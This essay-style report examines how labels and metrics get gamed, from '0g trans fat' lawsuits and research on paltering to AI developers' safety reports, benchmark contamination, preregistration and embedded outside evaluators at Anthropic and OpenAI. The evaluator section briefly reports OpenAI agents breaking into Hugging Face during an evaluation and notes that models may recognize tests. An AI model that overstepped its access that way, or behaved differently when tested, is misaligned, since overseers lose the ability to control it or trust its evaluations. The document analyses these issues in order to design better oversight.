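An experiment could measure the effect on buyers directly. A large company could show some of its teams the published scores before they choose a model, and have other teams choose after trying the models for a week without seeing the scores. It could then compare how many tasks each group completed and at what cost. To find out whether the scores misled anyone, the company would also need to ask the teams beforehand how well they expected each model to do, as Barahona and colleagues asked shoppers about cereal.

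## Whether an accurate label can deceive

Under FDA's rounding rule, a food maker lists 0 grams of trans fat on the Nutrition Facts panel when a serving contains 0.4 grams. American courts have disagreed about whether the maker may repeat that zero on the front of the package.

Nestlé put "0g Trans Fat" on the front of its Coffee-mate creamers, which contained partially hydrogenated oil, and a customer, Troy Backus, sued under California law. States can't impose food-labeling requirements that differ from federal ones, so the suit could proceed only if federal rules did not authorize the "0g" statement. In *Backus v. Nestlé USA, Inc* (Chesney, 2016), a federal trial judge found that the rules did authorize it and dismissed the case. FDA rules required the Nutrition Facts panel to list zero, and the agency wanted the rest of the label to be consistent with the panel. The judge cited seven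 earlier decisions that reached the same conclusion.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, however, had recently let a suit proceed over the words "No Trans Fat" on a spread called Benecol, in *Reid v. Johnson & Johnson & McNeil Nutritionals, LLC* (Callahan, 2015). Judge Chesney distinguished the two cases, reasoning that "no" means "not any", while "0g" is a rounded value. In *When Zero Means Some, Confusion Reigns*, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2016) ridiculed a rule under which "zero" means "some" but "no" means "none".

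In *Hawkins v. The Kroger Company* (2018), the Ninth Circuit let a suit go ahead from a shopper who had spent 15 years buying breadcrumbs labeled "0g Trans Fat per serving". The judges saw no rational difference between "zero" and "0". They repeated their holding from the Benecol case that a duty to state a fact on the nutrition panel is "not a license to make that statement elsewhere on the product". The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, had reached the opposite result on Benecol's "No Trans Fat" claim, according to the National Law Review's *Third Circuit Finds Certain Food Labeling Claims Expressly Preempted* (2013), though its opinion did not set a precedent.

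### Why the place mattered

FDA has one set of rules for numbers on the Nutrition Facts panel, including how to round them, and another for the rest of the package. On the front, the same number is a "nutrient content claim", which must not be misleading in any respect. FDA allowed makers to advertise "no fat" and "no saturated fat" on foods with less than half a gram per serving, but decided not to allow the equivalent claim for trans fat because it lacked enough scientific information.

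The distinction also makes sense apart from the regulations. FDA requires the maker to print the zero on the panel, but the maker chooses to put it on the front to sell the product, so it is responsible for that choice.

Makers also could not rely on the ingredient list to correct the impression, because the Ninth Circuit doubted that typical shoppers knew that partially hydrogenated oil contains trans fat. Benecol's maker had explained the rounding, but inside the package, where shoppers would normally see it only after paying.

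When the breadcrumb case returned to the trial court, the judge ruled that the claim on the front of the package broke the federal rule. The shopper still had to prove that she had relied on the claim, as a legal blog post, *surveys/expert evidence of deception still not required in consumer protection claims* (2021), explains. Judge Chesney let a later suit over Coffee-mate continue, although the buyer had testified that he had known since the 1990s which ingredient contained trans fat. The buyer later said he had misspoken. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit's Ingredients List Rule Keeps Nestlé in Hot Water* reports that the judge thought even that knowledge didn't settle whether he should have checked the ingredients.

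### Misleading claims that the rules allow

Makers win these cases when FDA has authorized the claim for the front of the package. The front of I Can't Believe It's Not Butter! Spray advertised 0 calories and 0 grams of fat per serving. Buyers sued, alleging that a 12-ounce bottle contained 1,160 calories and 124 grams of fat. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the maker in *Pardini v. Unilever United States, Inc.* (Bress and Lucero, 2023) because the product was a spray, FDA had set the serving size for sprays, and both amounts rounded to zero at that size. Buyers who thought the serving size unrealistic had to complain to FDA or Congress. Judge Lucero dissented, arguing that the maker had not yet proved that the product belonged with sprays instead of butter.

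Protein claims can mislead in a different way. Kashi advertised "11g Protein" on a cereal, and buyers objected that the body can't use all of the protein in some foods. In *Nacarino v. Kashi Co* (Christen, 2023), the same court held that FDA's rules allow the unadjusted figure on the front if the panel also gives a percentage of the daily value adjusted for quality. The daily value is 50 grams, so 20 grams would be 40 percent before the adjustment. If the panel lists 30 percent instead, the protein is of lower quality. Few shoppers are likely to do that calculation. The court added that federal law would not protect a claim like "11g Digestible Protein", because the rules don't authorize the extra word.

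These rulings depend on whether a regulator has approved a particular statement in a particular place, so a firm can win in court even if its label leaves many buyers with a false belief.

### Lying, paltering and silence

Suppose someone is selling a car that has twice failed to start in the past year, and a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. If the seller says no, the seller is lying. If the seller answers that it drives smoothly and started last week in freezing weather, both statements may be true, but the buyer will probably conclude that the car is reliable. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) calls this paltering, which means actively using true statements to create a false impression. If the buyer instead remarks that the car seems never to have had problems, and the seller doesn't correct the remark, the seller deceives by silence.

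By this definition, a maker palters if it repeats the panel's zero on the front of the package to make shoppers think the food contains no trans fat. Printing the zero on the panel itself is not paltering, because the maker has to do so.

When Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52 percent said they paltered (misled with true statements) in at least some of their negotiations, 57 percent said they misled by silence and 21 percent said they lied. About a third thought they were being honest when they paltered, compared with 5 percent when they lied.

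People are more willing to palter, or mislead with true statements, than to lie, even when lying is likely to earn them more. In an online experiment based on a car sale, some participants chose between the truth and a lie, and others between the truth and a palter. A sale earned them a dollar, and the chance of a sale was 80 percent with the lie, 60 percent with the palter and 30 percent with the truth. In the first group, 55 percent chose the lie, while 71 percent of the second group chose the palter.

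In another experiment, 80 students each negotiated the sale of a piece of land that was worth most to a commercial developer. The buyer, who secretly worked with the researchers, planned a commercial development. When the students asked about this, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by talking about the company's past experience with housing.

| Buyer's answer | Lowest price sellers would accept | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Honesty rating after sellers learned the truth (1 to 7) |
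|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 92% | 6.0 |
| Palter | $46.5 million | 8% | 3.0 |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% | 2.3 |

The palter worked almost as well as the lie, and sellers who found out were nearly as angry. The gap between the last two honesty ratings was not statistically significant, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference. In further experiments, people who paltered judged their behavior more favorably than the people they misled did. Participants also thought worse of a palter that answered a direct question than of an unprompted one.

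These were private bargains, and labels may be different because readers know a firm is addressing everyone at once. But a required field on a label is much like a direct question, so readers who discover a misleading answer may judge it harshly. Whether the firm did wrong depends on what it owed them, not on their reaction.

### Three views of one fund

The Mexican pension firm in the earlier example shifts its charges from contributions to balances. This lowers the official fee index, but a worker with a large balance pays 2,500 pesos more a year. We assume that the firm did this to lower the index and that every figure it publishes is correct.

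Albert Carr defended this sort of conduct in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", a 1968 essay in the *Harvard Business Review*. He compared business to poker, where bluffing isn't lying because everyone at the table expects it, and argued that a firm should obey the law but need not apply the ethics of private life. The best argument for this view is that written rules are public and the same for everyone, whereas managers who follow the "spirit" of a rule have to guess what it is and may lose customers to rivals who ignore it. On this view, the pension firm has done nothing wrong, and the regulator should fix its formula.

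Carr's poker argument is weaker for Mexican workers, because poker players know about bluffing and choose to play. The workers had to hold a pension account, and few can have suspected that a firm might be gaming the formula. The argument works better between a fund and a professional investor who knows how the index is built.

The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that society lets firms pursue profit because competition usually pushes them to make what people want at a low cost. This works only under certain conditions, such as buyers knowing what they are getting and the trade not harming outsiders. The law is meant to secure these conditions but can't cover everything. Under what Heath calls the market failures approach, a firm must not profit from gaps in the law, because the reason for allowing profit doesn't apply there.

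The index existed because workers understood fees poorly, so a firm that wins customers by exploiting the index's flaws profits from the problem the index was meant to solve. Heath's view would still allow the firm to ruin its rivals by charging less, but would forbid it from lobbying against a better formula.

Markets often have several failures at once, and exploiting one can partly offset another, which is a difficulty for Heath. Reynaert and Sallee found that gaming emissions tests probably left European car buyers better off, although it harmed everyone affected by the extra emissions. The pension firm can't offer a similar defense, because workers with large balances simply pay more.

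A third, much older view comes from Cicero. *On Duties* describes a merchant who brings grain to Rhodes during a famine and knows that more ships are on the way. He can get a very high price by keeping quiet. The Stoic philosopher Diogenes of Babylon thought a seller had to disclose only the defects that the law required. His pupil Antipater thought the merchant should tell the buyers about the ships, and Cicero agreed.

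A modern version of Antipater's view is that a seller who knows much more than the buyer owes the buyer the information needed to judge the risk, because a buyer who can't judge a risk hasn't really agreed to take it. The pension firm has each worker's salary and balance on file, so it could write to tell each of them how much more or less the new fees will cost. It would owe workers that letter even if it had changed its fees for an honest reason, without considering the index.

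This view is the most demanding for firms and can discourage them from learning things. If the merchant had to share everything, he would gain less by finding out about the other ships. That objection is weak for the pension firm, which needs the account records anyway.

### When the developer writes the fields

An AI developer is less able than a food or pension firm to defend a misleading report by pointing to the rules. The new reporting laws set the topics a safety report must cover but mostly let the developer choose the tests. A creamer maker can say that FDA required the zero on the panel, but a developer that chooses the test, the settings and the wording has made the kind of choice the creamer maker made on the front of the bottle. Carr's defense also loses its main support, because the developer writes many of the rules it claims to follow.

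The developer also knows which results it left out. Suppose its model completes 20 percent of the tasks in a test of dangerous biology with one attempt at each, but 70 percent with ten attempts and better tools. A developer that publishes neither figure is staying silent, but one that publishes only the 20 percent, hoping readers will conclude that the model can do little, is paltering.

The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2024 in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, a case about what companies tell investors. It held that investors can sue over half-truths under one part of the main antifraud rule, but not over pure silence. The Court compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert.

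Finally, the people at risk may never have used the model. Unlike a smoker, who chose to buy cigarettes, someone who dies in an attack that a model made easier had no part in the sale. For Heath, this adds a second market failure, because the harm falls on outsiders. Even buyers with perfect information might not care enough about that harm.

Antipater's view needs some adjustment when a product puts strangers at risk, because they can't refuse the risk the way a warned buyer can refuse the product. The developer therefore owes the information to people who can act on the strangers' behalf, such as regulators and independent evaluators. Telling them still doesn't give the developer the right to impose the risk.

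The objection that a duty to disclose discourages firms from looking for problems is more serious for AI than for pensions. A developer that had to disclose every worrying result could protect itself by running fewer tests, so a duty to disclose must come with a duty to test.

### How much a firm has to disclose

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure mostly fails. Buyers have to notice a disclosure, read it, understand it and use it, and often they don't even notice it. Each new disclosure also competes with the others for their attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler forms would help much, because the choices themselves are complicated. If they are right, a developer that published every test result would overwhelm its readers without informing them.

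Disclosure can work even when few people read it, as when food makers removed trans fat before they had to list it. But the objection does count against requiring firms to disclose everything. A more reasonable rule would require them to disclose whatever would change the reader's conclusion. American securities law similarly treats a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

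This duty can make a report shorter. A developer may leave out 50 results that agree with the ones it published, but not the 70 percent score in the example above. If it puts that score on page 250 and the 20 percent score in the summary, it has disclosed the result but still misled most readers, much as Benecol's maker did by putting its explanation inside the package.

Which results would change a conclusion depends on the reader. The biology score matters to an official deciding whether the model needs stronger safeguards, but not to a company choosing a model to draft its emails. The firm is also a biased judge of its own candor, since people who mislead others with true statements tend to judge the practice less harshly than the people they mislead. It could test a draft summary by asking outsiders what they conclude from it, then showing them the omitted results and asking again. If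 many change their minds, the firm should rewrite the summary.

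## Making a label harder to game

Firms game a label when doing so is profitable. The label's designers can make gaming more expensive, and readers can reduce what firms gain from it by relying on the label less.

### Relying on a score less

In the model in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), some firms are better at gaming a score than others, and all of them game more when readers give the score more weight. Because firms differ in how well they game, a high score can come from a good product or from a maker that is good at gaming.

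Suppose two AI developers have models with a true quality of 40, and two have models with a true quality of 60. In each pair, one developer can't game the score, while the other inflates it in proportion to the weight readers give it, by 20 points at full weight and 10 points at half weight. Readers know that the average quality is 50. To estimate a model's quality, they subtract the average score from the model's score, multiply the difference by the weight, and add the result to 50.

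| Weight readers give the score | Points a gaming developer adds | Typical error in readers' estimates (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.59 | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| 0.68 | 13.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 |

At full weight, the worse model from a developer that games the metric scores 60, the same as the better model from an honest developer. Readers then do no better than if they had ignored the scores.

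Readers who keep adjusting to the scores they see will end up giving them a weight of 0.68. A weight of 0.59 works slightly better because it discourages gaming, but only if readers can commit to it, which is hard. Once developers have responded to the lower weight, readers could improve their estimates by raising it to about 0.74, and developers who expect that will game more.

In this example, most of the improvement comes from not taking scores at face value, and commitment adds little. Frankel and Kartik show that commitment can matter much more when the firms with the worst products are the best at gaming their scores.

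A single buyer can't use this strategy because developers won't change their behavior for one customer, but the publisher of a popular index could use it by announcing a low weight for any benchmark that is easy to train for. The announcement matters, as *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* (2024) illustrates. The paper models a lender whose borrowers can manipulate their digital profiles to look better, and finds that the lender limits the data it uses if borrowers can see the limit, but otherwise tends to use all the data available.

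### A limit stricter than the real one

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies tests that lead to approval or rejection. Suppose a regulator wants to approve cars that emit no more than 100 grams of a pollutant. For each car, approval is worth $1,000 to the maker and faking a lower result costs $100 per gram, so no maker will fake more than 10 grams.

The regulator can then set the test limit at 90 grams. The maker of a car that emits 101 grams would have to spend $1,100 on faking to gain $1,000, so it doesn't try. The maker of a car that emits 95 grams can pass by spending $500 on faking, and that car deserves to pass. The right cars pass even though some of the results are false.

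This policy is uncomfortable because an honest maker with a 95-gram car fails unless it improves the car. The regulator also has to know what faking costs. If faking is cheap, even the best test gives some wrong results, and if it is free, the regulator learns nothing from the test unless someone can detect the faking.

AI developers can often train on leaked benchmark questions at almost no cost, so raising the pass mark wouldn't help much. Testers need questions the developer hasn't seen, or a way to find out whether it trained on the test questions.

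### Fixed units and exact values

The simplest remedy is for the regulator to choose the unit. Chile set its limits per 100 grams, for example, so cereal makers gained nothing from a smaller serving. The drawback is that a badly chosen unit then applies to everyone, as with the US serving size of one breath mint. For AI models, a regulator could require developers to report the success rate of attacks after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, which Anthropic has done voluntarily. A standard price per finished task would be harder to set, because someone would have to choose the tasks.

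A single total for all charges stops a fund from moving costs out of the reported fee. It works less well for charges that are hard to measure, as the European Union found with trading costs.

When a label gives exact values, firms are no longer rewarded for stopping just past a cut-off. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its own research by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

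An exact value can also give a false impression of precision. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A range avoids both problems, and a label can print it alongside a letter grade, which a shopper in a hurry may prefer.

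### Secret and changing questions

MLCommons has 12,000 secret prompts for its official AILuminate test and another 12,000 that developers can practice on. Anyone can download 1,200 of the practice prompts. Comparing results on the two sets can reveal gaming. If a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 0.5 percent of the practice prompts but 2 percent of the secret ones, its developer has probably trained it on the practice prompts.

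New questions have exposed inflated scores. Some models, for example, scored up to 8 points lower on a new set of grade-school math problems. But keeping questions secret does not fully prevent gaming. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, MLCommons has to send the prompts there, and the developer could keep a copy. A developer can also train a model on similar questions without seeing the real ones. This kind of training raised Olmo 3's score on MuSR puzzles it had not been trained on.

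The public can't check a secret test for wrong answers or unfair questions. A tester can partly solve this by publishing questions once it retires them. Before testing, it can also publish a fingerprint of the test, a short code computed from the file of questions. Changing one letter in the file would change the code, so anyone who later receives the file can confirm that the tester didn't swap questions after seeing the results. Until the tester releases the file, only an outside expert who has promised confidentiality can judge the questions.

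Changing the questions makes it harder to compare models over time. Test makers could replace 100 of a test's 500 questions each year and compare successive models on the 400 that stay, but those 400 have had the most time to leak. Running older models on the new questions is more reliable, as long as developers still offer those models.

### Registering a test in advance

Testers can sometimes determine a result by choosing the test settings. In *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) measured how often one small model used stereotyped words about Christian and Muslim men and women. They used four kinds of prompt and a limit of 5 percent, which they describe as typical of an audit. The model exceeded the limit for all four groups when it continued a story, but for none when it wrote a human resources memo. A developer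 that reported only the memos would have published a true but very misleading result.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes that testers register their plans before they run an evaluation, as most countries require for clinical trials. Testers first set the evaluation's goals, then design it and write a project plan, and they register all of this. They may change the plan but must document and justify each change. They publish the plan along with the results, so readers can see whether a planned test is missing from the results.

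Carro and colleagues point out that the largest developers give little information in recent model reports on why they chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others and left them out. In medicine and psychology, registration tends to reduce false positives, but PREP-Eval is too new to have similar evidence. It is also voluntary. Carro and colleagues expect it to be most valuable for small and medium-sized teams, although the big developers probably have more to gain from selective reporting.

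A clinical trial needs patients and can take years, but a developer can run many benchmarks in an afternoon, look at the scores and register its test plan the next day. One way to prevent this is to register a test for models that don't exist yet, because nobody can try the plan on them first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. On March 25, 2026, the researchers registered their datasets, 11 ways of setting up the models, their rules for excluding results and the criteria for which future models would count. They then tested the six eligible models that came out after that date.

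A regulator could ask developers to register the safety tests for their next model in the same way, before training begins. Some tests would turn out to be too easy by the time the model was ready. The developer could then add harder tests, but it would still have to report the registered ones. Registration also would not fix a test that was weak from the start.

### Every run, on a standard form

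Publishing every run stops a firm from reporting only its best one. Publishing just the number of runs also helps, because a reader who knows that a score is the best of 27 can allow for luck. But developers test many versions during training, and a report of all the results would be unreadable. A workable rule might require developers to publish every result of a registered test on any version they considered releasing, and only the number of other runs. A developer could still hide runs that nobody else knew about, so someone with access to the company's records would need to check.

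A standard form makes gaps in reporting easier to see. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short table that would appear wherever people find or use a model. The table lists the kinds of input and output and the languages the developer tested. For each ability, it gives the benchmark, the metric, the score without worked examples in the prompt, and the score with any other prompting method. Safety tests have their own section.

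Their sample card, for a version of the open model OLMo 2, shows a score of 85.1 on the math benchmark GSM8K with eight worked examples and "N.A" in the column for the score without any. Six of the nine ability tests have the same gap. Few readers would notice these gaps if the scores were reported in a paragraph of text.

EvalCards don't prescribe benchmarks or require developers to run a full set. This makes a card quick to write, which matters to small developers, but it also lets a developer choose tests that make its model look good. Dhar and colleagues themselves warn of "compliance washing", in which a developer satisfies a disclosure rule with incomplete or one-sided information.

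Scoring reports for completeness can show how much they leave out. By the measure that Reuel and colleagues use, the documentation for a typical benchmark is only 10.7 percent complete. But firms can game a completeness score too. If a form has 20 fields and 16 of them are harmless, a developer can reach 80 percent while leaving out the number of runs, the failed tests and anything else it wants to hide. It would be better to pick a few essential fields and treat a report missing any of them as incomplete, however many others the developer has filled in. Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a test to separate registration systems, so their form can't show whether the developer followed its plan.

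### Outside testers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some information can't go on any public form. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) explains that some evidence about its models' safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this evidence to outsiders, who publish their conclusions. It has given a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

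Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an evaluation. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

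OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares Apollo's terms at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | What the agreed assessment requires |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months |
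| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Disclosure of redactions | METR can disclose them and whether its findings depend on them | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

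The METR team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes.

Under a further condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the lack of confirmation limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

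The other three groups have different tasks. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results. It sets its own priorities within the access agreed for that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior. Goodfire will study the models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent testing.

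OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the program and the choice of testers. Limited access matters because a developer that sets the scope of an assessment can keep testers away from a problem without redacting anything.

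Even with broad access, an outside reviewer may be unable to publish all the evidence behind its conclusions. METR spent 11 weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic, using the staff time of about two and a half people. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers know what METR concluded from that evidence, but they have to trust its judgment.

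Gamed benchmarks may also have affected the study's results. On one index of ability, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure was only 1.4 for models from all developers. The difference may be because other developers tune their models more to benchmarks, or because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. METR could not tell which, even with access to internal data.

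Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to give up an audit.

These are serious objections, but METR has still published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed. In its review of the August risk report, METR thought the company's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. This shows that METR will disagree in public, but not how it would act if a finding threatened its access. A law guaranteeing that access would help more than another promise of independence. Anthropic's chief executive has compared the evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners don't need the bank's permission to stay.

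### Random checks and penalties

Inspectors can also test products that are already on sale. American carmakers do most emissions testing themselves, but the EPA audits the data and tests some of the vehicles, as Perez-Richet and Skreta note. An inspector could check an AI model through an ordinary customer account, at times the developer doesn't know in advance. If the model report says 1 percent of answers are unsafe and the inspector finds 30 unsafe answers to 1,000 similar requests, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

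Such a check would catch a developer that sold a different version from the one it tested. It wouldn't show why the versions differed, and a model might still recognize the test. It would also need legal backing, because the terms of service at six of nine companies could discourage outside testing.

Checks deter firms only if being caught is expensive. If gaming earns a firm $10 million and inspectors catch one case in 20, the fine has to exceed $200 million. Manipulation of French energy certificates fell after assessors and owners became liable for errors, which is some evidence that liability works. But a new calculation method was introduced at the same time and may explain part of the drop.

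Penalties have little effect on gaming that stays within the rules. A rule against designing a product for the test, like the EU's for appliances, covers more cases but requires proof of what the designers intended. Fining developers for bad test results will lead them to run easier tests or fewer of them. Fining them for hiding results avoids this problem, as long as they are also required to test.

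### Which remedy fits which kind of gaming

| Way of gaming | Most direct remedy | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the serving or other unit | The regulator fixes the unit | The fixed unit may not match how people use the product |
| Stopping just past a cut-off | Exact values, with a range where they are uncertain | Busy readers may prefer a grade |
| Moving charges out of the reported fee | One total for all charges | Some costs are hard to measure, and no single total fits every buyer |
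| Designing a product for the test | Random checks in ordinary use | A gap between test and use doesn't prove intent |
| Training a model on benchmark questions | Secret or changing questions | Developers can practice on similar questions |
| Publishing the best of several results | Advance registration and publication of every run | Developers can do trial runs in secret |
| Choosing a flattering comparison | Naming the comparison in advance | The firm can choose a poor one from the start |
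| Running a weak safety test | Outside testers with access and a right to publish | The developer controls access and can redact evidence |
| Filling in only the easy fields of a report | A short list of essential fields | Someone has to check that the answers are true |
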